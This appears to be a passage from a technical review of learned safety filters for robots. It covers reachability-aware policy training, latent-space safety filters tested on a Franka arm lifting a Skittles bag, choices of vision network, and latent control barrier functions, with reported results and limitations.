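A policy can also learn to stay away from danger, so that a filter has less to correct. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) trains a diffusion policy by trial and error, with a network that predicts how soon the robot will next break a safety rule. The network learns R(x), the average of a quantity that equals γ^τ if the next violation comes after τ steps and zero if there is no violation.

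With γ = 0.9, a certain violation in ten steps gives R = 0.35, as does a 35% chance of a violation now. R describes what will happen under the current policy, so it resembles 1 − π more than the reachability value V, which assumes the best possible corrections. The method, RADPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

new reward = reward − β·λ·R(next state)

β is a constant, and λ rises when recent episodes contain more violations than a set budget and falls when they contain fewer. To improve the policy, the software samples 32 actions in a given state, scores them by expected reward and trains the diffusion model to favour the better ones.

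The tests covered ten simulated tasks, with six training runs per setting. The budget allowed violations in 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, so a policy can meet it while in violation up to 2.5% of the time. RADPO earned more reward and had fewer violations than every competing method on two tasks that involve driving in a circle between walls. It also earned the most reward on two tasks that involve reaching a target among hazards. The other six tasks involved walking or swimming under a speed limit. No other method beat RADPO on both reward and violations in four of these, but other methods did better on the remaining two.

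Simsir and colleagues prove a bound on the average number of violations over N updates of λ. With their settings for one of the driving tasks, the bound is 25 + 50,000/N, provided λ never reaches its upper limit. Training on that task lasts about 3,000 full episodes, with at most one update per episode, so the bound is about 42 violations per episode by the end. It applies to the average during training, not to any particular policy or episode. They state that R is a learning signal and not a safety certificate.

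### Hazards that need a camera

Unlike the safety rules so far, a rule against spilling sweets from an open bag has no formula, because spilling depends on how the bag bends and where the sweets are inside it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the rule from camera images.

Their method begins with a world model, a network that compresses images into a code z and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled, then gives each code a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model finds a value function that satisfies a discounted version of

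V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(next code after action a) }

This is the safety Bellman equation with a learned score in place of h and learned predictions in place of the equations of motion. The filter predicts the code that the robot's next action will lead to. If that code's value is below a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the value function detected a failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

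In the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The team trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. They then trained a deliberately unsafe diffusion policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single Skittle, and the fourth was about a quarter of the bag. With so few runs, the true failure rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

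The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's. These bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model predicted their movement wrongly. With the classic M&M's, the filter started to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues also note that the world model must learn from some real failures, and that their implementation has no formal guarantee because of errors in the world model, classifier and value function.

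### Choosing how the robot sees

The filter's reliability depends partly on the vision network that turns images into codes. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared networks already trained on large collections of images. They tested the filters in three simulated tasks, with 50 episodes for each. In the first, a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. In the other two, a car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using an overhead camera in the second task and a camera on the car in the third. Each cell in the table gives the average number of time steps in violation per episode, then the success rate.

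| Vision network | Apple and bowl | Car, overhead camera | Car, onboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98, 36% | 8.18, 98% | 61.06, 100% |
| DINO-CLS, unchanged | 1.28, 34% | 4.96, 98% | 48.62, 44% |
| DINO-CLS, fine-tuned | 0.42, 44% | 0.60, 98% | 30.68, 26% |
| DINO, fine-tuned | 4.62, 36% | 2.58, 98% | 35.78, 26% |
| R3M, unchanged | 1.88, 38% | 8.44, 98% | 73.42, 86% |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 0.44, 50% | 7.90, 98% | 48.52, 32% |
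| VC-1, fine-tuned | 1.74, 0% | 7.26, 98% | 19.40, 24% |

DINO-CLS gave the most consistent results. It uses the same network as DINO but summarises an image in one short code, while DINO keeps a separate code for each part of the image. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that DINO's longer description makes the value function harder to learn. Training the vision network further together with the filter (fine-tuning) reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. But on the onboard-camera task, fine-tuning usually made the robot so cautious that the robot reached the goal less often, and an unsuitable network made the filter worse than no filter.

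A good failure classifier didn't ensure a good filter either. DINO's classifier was among the most accurate at estimating how close the robot was to failure, but its fine-tuned filter never had the fewest violations. Beyond detecting present danger, which is all the classifier has to do, the filter has to predict which dangers the robot can still avoid.

### A barrier in a learned code

In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) learn a barrier function instead of a value function. Their planner represents a robot arm by a code of seven numbers and moves the code step by step toward one that puts the hand at the target. A decoder turns the code at each step into joint angles, which become the arm's waypoints. Each planning step is also a step of the arm's path, so a barrier condition on successive codes limits the arm's motion, not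 just a series of draft plans.

A network B(z) learns to output at least 1 for safe codes and at most −1 for codes where the arm would hit an obstacle. A third training term penalizes B for falling too fast along the planner's steps. During planning, a minimum-norm filter enforces the barrier condition on B, but it caps each correction, so a step can still violate the condition where B's gradient is small.

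A separate geometric simulator checked each finished plan. A plan succeeded if the hand ended within 10 millimetres of the target and no waypoint touched an obstacle. With one fixed obstacle, the barrier succeeded in 75.6% of trials, 12 percentage points more than the best of 35 versions of an earlier collision-classifier method. With four possible obstacle positions, a barrier that took the position as an input succeeded in 83.8%. With random obstacles, the rate dropped to 33.0%. The simulator checked only the waypoints, so a plan that counted as a success could still hit an obstacle between them.

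Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to the training data. The barrier was trained on steps from a planner that ignores obstacles, but its corrections move the planner to codes that those steps never reached. The obstacles were cylinders of known size, so the study does not test hazards that only a camera can detect, such as a spill.
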